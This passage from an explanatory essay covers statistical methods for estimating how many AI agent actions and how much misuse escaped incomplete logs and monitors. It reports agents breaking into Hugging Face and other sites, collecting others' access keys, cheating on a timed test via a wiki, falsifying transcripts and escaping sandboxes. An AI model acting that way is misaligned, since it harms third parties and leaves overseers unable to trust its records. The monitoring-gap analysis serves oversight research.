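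The estimate can also be too low when some actions are harder to record than others, even if nothing ever fails. Suppose an agent takes 50 easy actions and 50 hard ones, and each log has a 90 per cent chance of recording each easy action and a 10 per cent chance of recording each hard one. Each log will hold about 50 actions, and about 41 will be in both. The formula gives a total of 61, when the true total is 100. The logs overlap so much because both hold mostly easy actions. The problem goes away if one of the two logs is equally likely to record every kind of action, even if the other isn't.

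Dependence can also raise the estimate. If one log mainly records network requests and the other mainly records changes to files, they will share few actions, and the formula will give a very high estimate of the number of actions that both logs missed.

Finally, the analyst has to match the records correctly. If 6 of the 30 shared actions look different in the two logs and the analyst counts each as two separate actions, the overlap falls to 24 and the estimate rises to 125. If the analyst wrongly matches 6 pairs of different actions, the overlap rises to 36 and the estimate falls to 83.

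### Why the logs cannot show that they are independent

The effect of dependence can be written with an odds ratio, $\theta$. This is the odds that an action in the first log is also in the second, divided by the same odds for an action that is not in the first log. In the example, the odds for actions in the first log are 30 to 30. For the others they are 20 to $u$, where $u$ is the unknown number of actions in neither log. So

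$$\theta=\frac{30/30}{20/u}=\frac{u}{20},\qquad u=20\,\theta.$$

If the records are independent, $\theta$ is 1 and 20 actions are missing. In the network failure case, $\theta$ is 2.25 and 45 are missing. Every value of $\theta$ fits the three observed counts perfectly, so the analyst can't determine from the counts which one is right.

With a third log, the analyst can estimate the dependence between each pair of logs. Three logs sort the actions into eight groups according to which logs recorded them, but the analyst can count only seven, because the eighth consists of actions that no log recorded. To estimate the eighth, analysts usually assume that the dependence between any two logs is the same for actions that the third log recorded and for actions that it missed. Theodoro cites statistical work showing that some assumption of this kind is always necessary and that the data can't test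 it, so the analyst has to justify it from knowledge of how the logs work.

### A test with the true count kept aside

Theodoro's November 2026 study of unlogged agent actions tests the method where the right answer is known. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with no shared numbering for their actions. A central service carried out every action and kept a complete ledger, which the estimators could not read.

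The estimators used three incomplete records: the telemetry that the programs sent about their own calls, the access logs of the servers that received those calls, and the end state of the environment, meaning the data and outgoing messages that existed when the run ended. The telemetry and the access logs each passed through a relay. Theodoro killed both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so the losses were real and came from ordinary software with its default settings.

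On average, the telemetry missed 19 per cent of actions, the access logs missed 30 per cent, and 6.8 per cent of actions were in no record. The end state missed about two fifths of actions because agents had later overwritten or undone their effects. The main estimator combined the telemetry and access logs into one record, used the end state as the other, and applied the two-log formula. Its interval was wider to allow for losses that varied between sessions.

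Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 that failed checks on how they had gone. The 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of the other 277 runs (97 per cent). The typical error was about 4 actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Counting the 23 excluded runs as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300 (90 per cent), which is too uncertain to show that the method meets the study's target of 90 per cent.

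Counting every excluded run as a failure is probably too harsh. Most of the exclusions happened when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was low on battery, and none was of either kind that heavy log loss could have caused. Twenty of the excluded runs left full records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those. The reuse of the same 216 sessions across runs is a better reason for caution, because it means the 277 runs contain less information than 277 independent trials would. The study also used only one test rig, with one outage in each two-minute run.

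Without the end state, the method failed almost completely. When estimated from the telemetry and access logs alone, the range contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The same outage had stopped both logs, as in the example of the network failure. Theodoro deliberately made them fail at the same time, so the result doesn't show that two telemetry logs are always useless together.

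The ledger also shows why the main estimate worked. The end state contained 59.6 per cent of the actions that both telemetry and access logs had lost, and 60.4 per cent of the rest, so whether an action appeared there was nearly independent of whether both logs had lost it. This was partly because sessions started at different times, so outages hit them at different stages. Agents had more time to undo early actions, and the end state held only 44 per cent of those from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81 per cent from the last fifth. If an outage had hit every session in its first fifth, the estimate would have been too low by roughly a third of an action for every action lost.

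An analyst without a ledger can at least try several values of $\theta$. When Theodoro varied $\theta$ from 1 to 1.5, the resulting interval contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs and was on average about a quarter wider than the main interval. But Theodoro chose that range after seeing the results, and a real investigator would have to choose it in advance.

### How the estimate fails without warning

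In four earlier studies, Theodoro kept complete logs of live agents and then simulated the loss of entries. Each success rate below is the share of 95 per cent intervals that contained the true count.

When Theodoro matched records by what the action did, the success rate was 89.3 per cent on office tasks and 40.1 per cent on infrastructure tasks. With exact identifiers, it was 94.8 and 94.6 per cent. Agents often repeat actions. If an agent sends the same reminder twice and each log is missing a different copy, matching by content mistakes the two remaining records for a single action that appears in both logs.

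When agents could use the batch tool mentioned earlier, which leaves one log entry per script, the success rate was 75.9 per cent. The estimator still reported missing actions in 99.5 per cent of these simulations, so an analyst can't conclude that it has found all the missing actions just because it reports some. Extracting individual actions from the scripts did not help if a log lost all of a script's actions together. The success rate was then 46.9 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent when the log lost them one at a time.

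The most worrying failure occurred when the chance of losing a record depended on the action it recorded. Theodoro made the logs more likely to lose actions that the end state couldn't show. Raising the loss rate for those actions by a tenth cut the success rate to 64.7 per cent, and raising it by a fifth cut it to 18.7 per cent. The intervals were barely wider than before, so nothing in the output indicated a problem. Raising the loss rate by four fifths brought the success rate back up to 90.7 per cent, but only because the intervals became almost 50 times as wide.

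Losing actions in blocks of 12 lowered the success rate to 55.9 per cent. This failure is easier to repair. In a further comparison, an interval that allowed for differences between sessions restored the rate to 95.2 per cent, but it was two and a half to three times as wide.

From these results, Theodoro derives six conditions for using the method:

1. No trustworthy counter numbers every action, since otherwise an estimate is unnecessary.
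2. The analyst can match records exactly, using an identifier that the model can't change.
3. At least two logs record each action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. That record is as likely to show the actions that the other logs lost together as it is to show the rest.
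6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

An investigator has to check these conditions by studying how the logging was set up, because the estimate looks just as convincing when they fail. The fifth is the hardest to check because it specifies how often a record shows actions missing from the other logs, and outside an experiment nobody has a list of those actions. Theodoro's software can check a few of the conditions from a map of the logs, but not whether the map is accurate.

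### When counting the gaps is better

If a trusted counter numbers every action, investigators may not need to estimate how many entries are missing. If the counter's last number is 1,000 and investigators find 940 entries, 60 are missing. If the counter's last number is lost, gaps in the numbering of the surviving entries still show most of the losses, and investigators only need to estimate how many entries were lost after the last surviving one.

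Theodoro compared such a counter with the three-log estimate on the office tasks. The counter numbered each action that reached a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. These simulations are separate from those above, so two of the success rates differ slightly.

| How the logs lost actions | Capture-recapture | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, independently | 95.2% | 94.4% |
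| A fifth more often if the end state couldn't show them | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| In blocks of 12 | 57.4% | 0% |
| At a rate shared by all three logs in a session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| One at a time, with 5% of actions bypassing the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

The counter is the better choice, and gives narrower intervals, if every action passes through it and the logs lose entries independently. But an action that bypasses the counter leaves no gap in the numbering, so the method fails when even one action in twenty does this. Neither method works when all the logs lose unusually many entries in the same session. An investigator who has both methods should use both, and treat a large disagreement between them as a sign that some actions bypassed the counter.

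### How METR measured the completeness of its transcripts

Wijk and colleagues used a simpler form of this reasoning when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had a copy of the agents' message board and a set of transcripts, both from OpenAI's test runs. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have a transcript that shows an agent writing it. So they drew messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

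The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to their author. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced 6 of the 15. It also searched for the authors of about 300 other messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, the transcripts seemed to cover roughly 30 per cent of the activity. The sample of 15 was very small, and tracing 3 of them gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 45 per cent, but this was enough to show that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts.

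OpenAI then provided a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and 6 more to an agent whose transcript they had, or to a script that such an agent had written. In some of those 6 cases, the agent's transcript ended before the message appeared. In others, a reset had wiped the relevant part of the transcript, and the agent later reasoned about its own messages without remembering that it had sent them.

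The uncertainty in the 93 per cent can be calculated by finding every true share $p$ for which a result of 93 out of 100 would lie within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|0.93-p|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}.$$

This gives a 95 per cent interval of 86.3 to 96.6 per cent, which fits the investigators' figure of a bit over 90 per cent. They also used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity. Of the 100 messages sampled, 99 had an author in the set, which gives an interval of 94.6 to 99.8 per cent for that share. Wijk and colleagues put it at "well over 95%", which is probably right, but a sample of 100 is slightly too small to establish it.

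The board was a good check on the transcripts because resets did not erase its messages. But OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board would be missing from both records, and sampling more messages would not reveal it. The sample also represents messages rather than agents, so an agent that posted only twice had little chance of affecting the result. The tracing relied on AI agents that the investigators considered unreliable, although a match to one specific action is easier to check than most of what those agents reported.

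### Records that other organisations keep

A company whose own logs are incomplete can often find another record outside the company. When an agent logs in to a website or downloads a file, the organisation at the other end may record it, and a disk failure at the company won't affect that record.

OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face partly by comparing records in this way. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating suspicious activity in the company's test environment found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

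The credentials matched exactly, but two attackers can steal the same credential, and OpenAI says only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. The server name was stronger evidence, because another attacker would have had little reason to leave traces of a server that OpenAI ran for its own research.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the ones "that we were able to recover", according to its report as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Matching these with OpenAI's transcripts could give an estimate of how many actions both records missed. However, Hugging Face drew on logs that the agents had left on a hijacked server, so anything that stopped an agent from logging there might also have affected its transcript.

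Other outside records are public, such as those of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the non-profit Transluce, searched these records and found that agents had been using the service to reach websites they couldn't open directly. It found such activity from 6 March 2026, at least two months earlier than anyone had reported, and weaker signs of it from November 2025. It also found three attempts to hack providers of public data, and links two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

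In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a second public record, a Portuguese web archive that had stored over 200,000 requests by agents to a US Department of Education website on one day in June. The requests match a question from a published AI benchmark, which suggests they came from training or testing rather than from a public product.

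None of the hacking attempts in these two records seems to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues warned in their first report that the public records were incomplete and that they couldn't rule out successful attempts elsewhere. The Australian government announced a successful attempt the same day. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June, opened non-public files there and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian site in Transluce's report was a different one. Anyone who had concluded from the public records that no attempt had succeeded would have been wrong.

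It is often hard to tell whose agents appear in an outside record. More than 10,000 requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai", but these were only about one in twenty of the total. In two of the five investigations on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, the model and its operator are listed as unknown. A company trying to match such records to its own logs would usually have to rely on what the agent did, and that kind of matching failed in Theodoro's studies.

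The pace of new discoveries gives some indication of how many sites remain unfound. After a report in early September 2026 that agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test, volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). If two people independently find ten sites each and nine are the same, the formula suggests about 11 sites in all. If only two are the same, it suggests about 50. But volunteers want to find something new, so they avoid places that others have already searched. That reduces the overlap between their finds and makes the estimate too high.

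One of these discoveries closely resembles the officer's event. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents collecting access keys that people had left exposed online and using them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was meant for the public, but nobody had given the agents those keys.

The officer could therefore ask the outside services her company's agents use whether they have seen logins with keys the company didn't issue. Suppose the services would have an even chance of noticing such a login, whatever happened to the company's own log. Her detection probability then rises from 0.72 to 0.86, and if they find nothing, her estimate falls from 3.0 to 1.5 per cent. That is lower than the 2.2 per cent she could reach with a perfect monitor, because outside records also cover the 20,000 lost sessions.

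### Missing actions and missing misbehaviour

If capture-recapture shows that 20 of an agent's 100 actions are in no log, anywhere from none to all of those 20 may have been misuse. The method can't estimate misuse directly when nobody has found any, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

When investigators have found some incidents, they can compare two searches, but the searches are rarely independent. Anthropic's wider search of its test runs found only the four break-ins it already knew about, so the formula gives a total of $4\times4/4=4$, which would mean that none were missed. But Anthropic designed the wider search after studying those four break-ins, so it was not independent of the earlier findings.

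The officer can still use a count of missing actions to check her coverage. She has assumed that each surviving log is complete. Suppose she randomly samples 100 logins from a separate login server's records, all from sessions whose logs survive, and finds 93 of them in those logs. Her detection probability falls to $0.8\times0.93\times0.9$, or about 0.67, and her estimate rises from 3.0 to 3.5 per cent. The interval calculated above for 93 out of 100 gives a range of 3.3 to 4.0 per cent.

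This correction assumes that the logs are as likely to record a login with a stolen key as any other login. Nearly all the logins in her sample will be ordinary, so the 93 per cent describes those. An agent may use a stolen key from inside a script that the log records as one entry, or may try to alter its transcript afterwards. In either case the true figure for misuse is lower than 93 per cent, and a larger sample of ordinary logins would make the estimate for ordinary logins more precise without correcting the one for misuse.

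## Why observers with different evidence should give different estimates

The officer can read her company's logs, sample its login records and ask other organisations what they saw. A customer usually has only the company's public statement. Both are asking about the same 100,000 finished sessions, but they shouldn't expect to reach the same probability.

The rule behind this is the requirement of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap named in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). People who use probabilities to decide what to believe must base them on all the evidence they have at the time. The requirement applies to each person's own evidence, so the officer would break it by ignoring a failed test of her monitor, but a customer who has never heard of the test would not break it by leaving the test out of an estimate.

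### A statement that nothing was found

Suppose the officer and an outsider both start at 10 per cent. The officer ran the search, found nothing, and gets 3.0 per cent from the empty-search formula. The outsider reads the company's statement, "We found no evidence of misuse." She agrees that the search had a 0.72 chance of finding the event, but she thinks that if it had, there is a 0.5 chance the company would have hidden the finding and published the same statement.

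If the event happened, she could be reading this statement because the search missed it, which has probability 0.28, or because the company hid what it found, which has probability 0.36. Her posterior is therefore

$$\frac{0.10\times0.64}{0.10\times0.64+0.90}\approx0.066,$$

or 6.6 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 had the event and 72 of those found it. If 36 admit it, the other 964 all publish the same statement, and 64 of them had the event. The outsider can't tell these 964 companies apart, so she should estimate 6.6 per cent for each. The searchers know whether they found the event. In 36 of the 964 companies they did, and in the other 928 they should estimate 3.0 per cent, because 28 of those companies had an event that the search missed.

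Hiding a finding works like one more stage at which a search can fail. If the company would hide a finding with probability $w$, the outsider can replace the detection probability $d$ with $d(1-w)$, here 0.36. If she thinks the company would always hide a finding, she learns nothing from the statement and stays at 10 per cent.

The outsider's estimate should also depend on how the company would hide a finding. If the company might stay silent but would never lie, she can trust its statement that it found no evidence, and her estimate should be 3.0 per cent, the same as the officer's. But if companies stay silent about half of their findings and a fifth of the searches that find nothing, silence should raise her estimate from 10 to about 19 per cent.

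The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why an estimate based on more evidence should count as better if each estimate follows correctly from its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 that people who use free evidence can expect their decisions to turn out at least as well on average as if they had ignored it. The same is true of the accuracy of their estimates. Across the 964 companies, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.028 for the searchers' estimates and 0.062 for the outsider's. The outsider's estimate is reasonable given her evidence, but she would do well to ask for more evidence.

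### How someone came to learn a fact

The outsider had to consider what the company would have said in other circumstances. Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk showed why in *Some Teasers Concerning Conditional Probabilities* (1982). In one of their puzzles, we meet Mr Smith, who has two children, walking with a boy he introduces as his son, and we have to estimate the probability that the other child is also a boy.

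The probability that both children are boys depends on how Mr Smith chose his companion. Families with one boy and one girl are twice as common as families with two boys. If he took one of his children at random, a father of two boys was twice as likely to appear with a boy, which offsets that difference and makes the probability one half. If he always takes a son when he has one, both kinds of father were equally likely to appear with a boy, so the probability is one third. We learn in both cases that he has a son, but that fact alone doesn't settle the probability.

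Glenn Shafer argued in *Conditional Probability* (1985) that updating on new information by the usual rule requires a protocol, which specifies in advance what a person might learn in each circumstance. The officer has such a protocol, because her monitor reads every surviving log and reports whatever it flags. The outsider doesn't know the company's protocol for publishing, so her "half the time" was a guess at it.

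A company might show a journalist 100 session logs, all clean. If the journalist picked the sessions at random, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that misuse occurred in at most about 3 per cent of sessions. If the company picked them because they were clean, it could have shown 100 clean logs even if half its sessions involved misuse.

The exact scope of a statement also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors, run over recent internal tests of unreleased models, found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. This finding covers only tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, whereas the break-ins it had disclosed in July happened in an outside partner's environment. But Anthropic also volunteers that models had exploited various mistakes in how its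 sandboxes were set up, without compromising any outside system. This admission is some evidence that the company doesn't hide everything unflattering. If the outsider had thought that half of companies always disclose their findings and half never do, one such admission would lower her estimate from 6.6 to 3.0 per cent.

### Pooling evidence instead of averaging estimates

Suppose two reviewers each start with an estimate of 10 per cent and each run a search that finds nothing. The first search had a detection probability of 0.72, which lowers the first reviewer's estimate to 3.0 per cent. The second had a detection probability of 0.5, which lowers the second reviewer's estimate to 5.3 per cent. A manager might average the two and report 4.1 per cent.

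That is too high. The first reviewer should become more confident that nothing happened on hearing that a second search also failed, but averaging makes the first reviewer less confident. If the searches fail independently, both would miss the event with probability $0.28\times0.5=0.14$, and the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.14}{0.10\times0.14+0.90}\approx0.015,$$

or 1.5 per cent. The same answer follows from multiplying the two reviewers' posterior odds and dividing by the prior odds, which would otherwise count twice.

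Reviewers can therefore pool their results only if they report more than a final estimate. The likelihood ratio is the most useful number to share, and here it is 0.28 for one search and 0.5 for the other. A third person who started with a 50 per cent estimate of misuse could apply both ratios and get 12 per cent.

They also need to know how much the searches overlap. The second search might consist of asking outside services about strange logins, which could succeed even for sessions whose logs are gone. A second monitor reading the same 80,000 logs would miss those sessions just as the first did, so the pooled estimate would be between 2.5 and 3.0 per cent, depending on how often the two monitors miss the same cases.

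Averaging makes more sense when two people have the same evidence and judge it differently. Suppose both reviewers have read the same monitor's results, but one puts its recall at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, giving estimates of 3.0 and 6.3 per cent. Neither has evidence the other lacks, so someone who trusts them equally should average their estimates to get about 4.7 per cent.

Failing to pool evidence can do harm even within one company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, around the end of May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent under test using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI,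 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Someone who knew about both earlier sightings and the announcement would have had reason to put a much higher probability on OpenAI's own agents being responsible than the people making that enquiry presumably did. An organisation can have enough evidence to justify a suspicion even when no one person in it does.

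### When two people can't agree to disagree

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to imply that disagreements like the one between the officer and the outsider can't last. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The two people may have different evidence and need not reveal it.

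Suppose the officer in the running example tells the outsider, "My probability is 3.0 per cent," and the outsider is certain the officer is sincere. A searcher who had found misuse would have said 100 per cent, so the outsider can infer that the search found nothing and should also say 3.0 per cent. The gap between 3.0 and 6.6 per cent lasts only because she can't be certain that the company is telling her what its searchers believe.

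Real cases rarely meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. It requires observers to share a prior, but different reasonable priors for a rate of misuse gave estimates between 2.5 and 28 per cent after the same search. The posteriors are seldom common knowledge either, since companies usually publish a phrase such as "very low" instead of a number. The theorem also assumes that each observer knows what the other could have learned, but an outsider who doesn't know which logs a company searched can't infer its evidence from its estimate. And a company facing lawsuits has reasons to publish a lower figure than its staff believe.

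John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that people who exchange only their probabilities may agree on a different answer from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. Suppose one log records whether an agent received key A or key B, a separate log records which of the two it used, and two reviewers each see a different log. If all four combinations were equally likely, each reviewer gives a 50 per cent probability that the agent used the wrong key. Exchanging these estimates will never change them, but the reviewers would know the answer if they compared the logs.

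### What outside reviewers can see and say

Outside reviewers with special access have more evidence than the public but less than the officer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. The review judges a general risk rather than one past event, but differences in evidence affect both kinds of estimate in the same way. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

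The officer was more reassured than the outsider because she knew that the search had really come up empty, but here the people with more evidence were less reassured. If the public evidence about the officer's monitor suggested a recall of 0.9, but private examples suggested 0.6, someone who had seen the examples would put the probability of the event at 5.5 per cent instead of 3.0. Outsiders who can't see the examples can raise their estimates if a trustworthy reviewer reports that the examples suggest a lower recall, although they have to guess by how much.

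Jurkovic and colleagues still agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their verdict therefore gives some reason to think that no model caused a catastrophe, but much less reason to think that the monitoring would have caught a smaller misdeed.

Readers also have to allow for what a company might have stopped a reviewer from publishing. The reviewers disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during the company's checks. That removes most of the worry about this review, but outsiders might never learn of a review that a company vetoed.

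Two other METR assessments concern how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not misbehaviour, but they show how much evidence a redaction can remove. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe the redactions that mattered to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't redo the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, and METR notes that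 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators always indicate whether redactions are material to their conclusions. They also want developers to have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, so that a company can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Declaring whether redactions are material takes little effort and gives the outsider part of the protocol that Shafer asked for, without revealing secrets.

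Some limits on a review never appear as redactions. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face break-in, so their report is no evidence that agents behaved well in June. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact content and could refuse future access to reviewers whose work it disliked. The second worry is harder to dismiss, because reviewers who soften a sentence to keep their access leave no redaction. But whatever influence OpenAI had, it did not keep very damaging findings out of the report, which describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company and many trying to falsify their transcripts.

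Insiders may also know the share of activity that a company monitors much more precisely than outsiders do. For three weeks in July and August 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, with access to its code and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), this work produced a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's staff, which focused largely on estimating what fraction of agent activity the company monitors. Suppose an outsider knew only that a company monitors between 50 and 95 per cent of its activity, with a recall of 0.9. After an empty search, her estimate of the probability of misbehaviour could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.8 per cent. Someone who had read a report with the exact share could give a single figure.

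### How the public count of OpenAI incidents grew

The public's evidence about OpenAI's agents changed greatly in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into Hugging Face. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added that the agents had got into a user's account at another service and the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Axios reports that they had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

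In early September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* (2026) revealed the agents' use of the German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters published. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so would not have belonged in a report on it.

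Several larger counts appeared within days. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites* (2026) reported at least 10 additional sites, and Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported at least 12. A group of volunteers told Axios that it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, counted 18, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026).

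These figures shouldn't be added, because the investigators were following the same trail and their lists probably overlap. They also count websites, while the July disclosure was about a break-in. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (2026) describes the agents' use of the additional sites as closer to spam than to hacking. The agents were also taking tests rather than serving customers.

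The rising count reflects new public evidence and doesn't mean that the agents were behaving worse in September. Yoon dates the activity he found to between May and July, so it was over, or nearly over, when OpenAI made its first disclosure. An outsider who said in late July that there had probably been no other incidents of this kind may have reasoned well from the evidence she had, but in September she should have thought it much more likely that there had been others by July.

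How much she could infer from OpenAI's silence in between depends on the kind of event. OpenAI told ITPro that its wider review was continuing, that it was prioritising cases with the most severe effects on others, and that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. Such a review is more likely to have reached a serious break-in than a few messages on a hobbyist's wiki. Suppose that by September OpenAI had a 0.8 chance of having found and disclosed any second serious break-in, but only a 0.1 chance for a spam-like case. Someone who started at 50 per cent for each should, after hearing of neither, fall to 17 per cent for the break-in but only to 47 per cent for the spam.

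Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. An outsider can make an estimate without deciding who is right. If she gives the reports of resistance some weight, she should treat OpenAI's silence about further incidents as somewhat weaker evidence that there were none.

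Unanswered questions need similar care. The US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at the AI security company Irregular, had noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July. He complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's response had not addressed this. A company that had noticed something might well avoid the question, but so might one that had noticed nothing and whose lawyers told it to answer as little as possible. If a company that had noticed something would leave the question unanswered 90 per cent of the time, and one that hadn't would do so 60 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Someone who initially put the chance that anyone had noticed something at 10 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent.

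### Reviews that begin with a tip

Companies often search their logs because something has already made them suspicious. Suppose that, among 1,000 companies like the officer's, an outsider reports a strange login to 30 of the 100 that had the event and, by mistake, to 18 of the 900 that didn't. Only these 48 companies search their logs. If a search has a 0.72 probability of detecting the event where it happened, about 22 of them, or 45 per cent, find misuse.

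Someone who read only the published reviews might conclude that nearly half of all companies had the event, when 10 per cent did. Treating an empty search after a tip like a routine one would make the estimate too low. The tip alone raises a company's probability from 10 to 62.5 per cent, and an empty search then lowers it to about 32 per cent. The officer, who had the same logs and monitor but no tip, reached 3.0 per cent.

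Anthropic began its July review after a different kind of tip, OpenAI's disclosure. Before then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. The disclosure showed that models could break out of tests, but it gave little evidence about whether Anthropic's had. Anthropic's findings therefore don't overstate its own rate as a review prompted by a victim's complaint would. But the disclosure led Anthropic to look first at cybersecurity tests, which it describes as unusually likely to produce such behaviour, so the rate it found there shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

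A tip also influences what people look for. Hours after Reuters reported on the German wiki, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more sites. He told Axios that he had given the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the first group of agents had used. This method is efficient at finding more traces of similar agents, but it would miss agents with different habits. Likewise, AI developers that have reported no break-ins may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

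### Events that would have removed their observers

A more extreme selection effect arises when an event would have left nobody who could ask whether it happened. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). "Anthropic" in the title refers to reasoning about the fact that observers exist, not to the company.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a huge asteroid impact, and an impact wipes out all observers on a planet 72 per cent of the time. Afterwards 928 planets still have observers, and 28 of them (3.0 per cent) have an impact in their past. The arithmetic is the same as for the company's empty search, with extinction in place of detection. Ćirković and colleagues argue that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from their own planet's history will tend to put it too low, and that the error grows with how destructive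 the event is.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues instead in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the effect does not bias estimates based on the historical record. The requirement of total evidence helps explain how he could be right. Suppose that impacts are always fatal, and that the chance of one during a planet's history is either 10 or 50 per cent, with both equally likely at first. Survivors will see no impacts in their past either way, so their clean record adds nothing to the fact that they survived. But their survival had a 90 per cent chance if the risk was low and a 50 per cent chance if it was high. If they count it as evidence, the probability of the lower risk rises to 64 per cent, the same as for someone who had watched the planet from a safe distance. Much of the dispute depends on whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence, and philosophers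 disagree about this.

The officer can largely ignore this debate, because an agent that used a stray key would almost certainly have left her in her job and able to ask what happened. Lost logs are a different problem, since she can see that they are missing and allow for it. The nearest parallel is a company that cannot answer a survey about agents because its own agent bankrupted it, though its creditors, customers and victims could still be asked. If misuse had a 5 per cent chance of closing a company, the survival of the officer's company would lower her prior only from 10 to 9.5 per cent.

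## When an estimate justifies saying that the event happened

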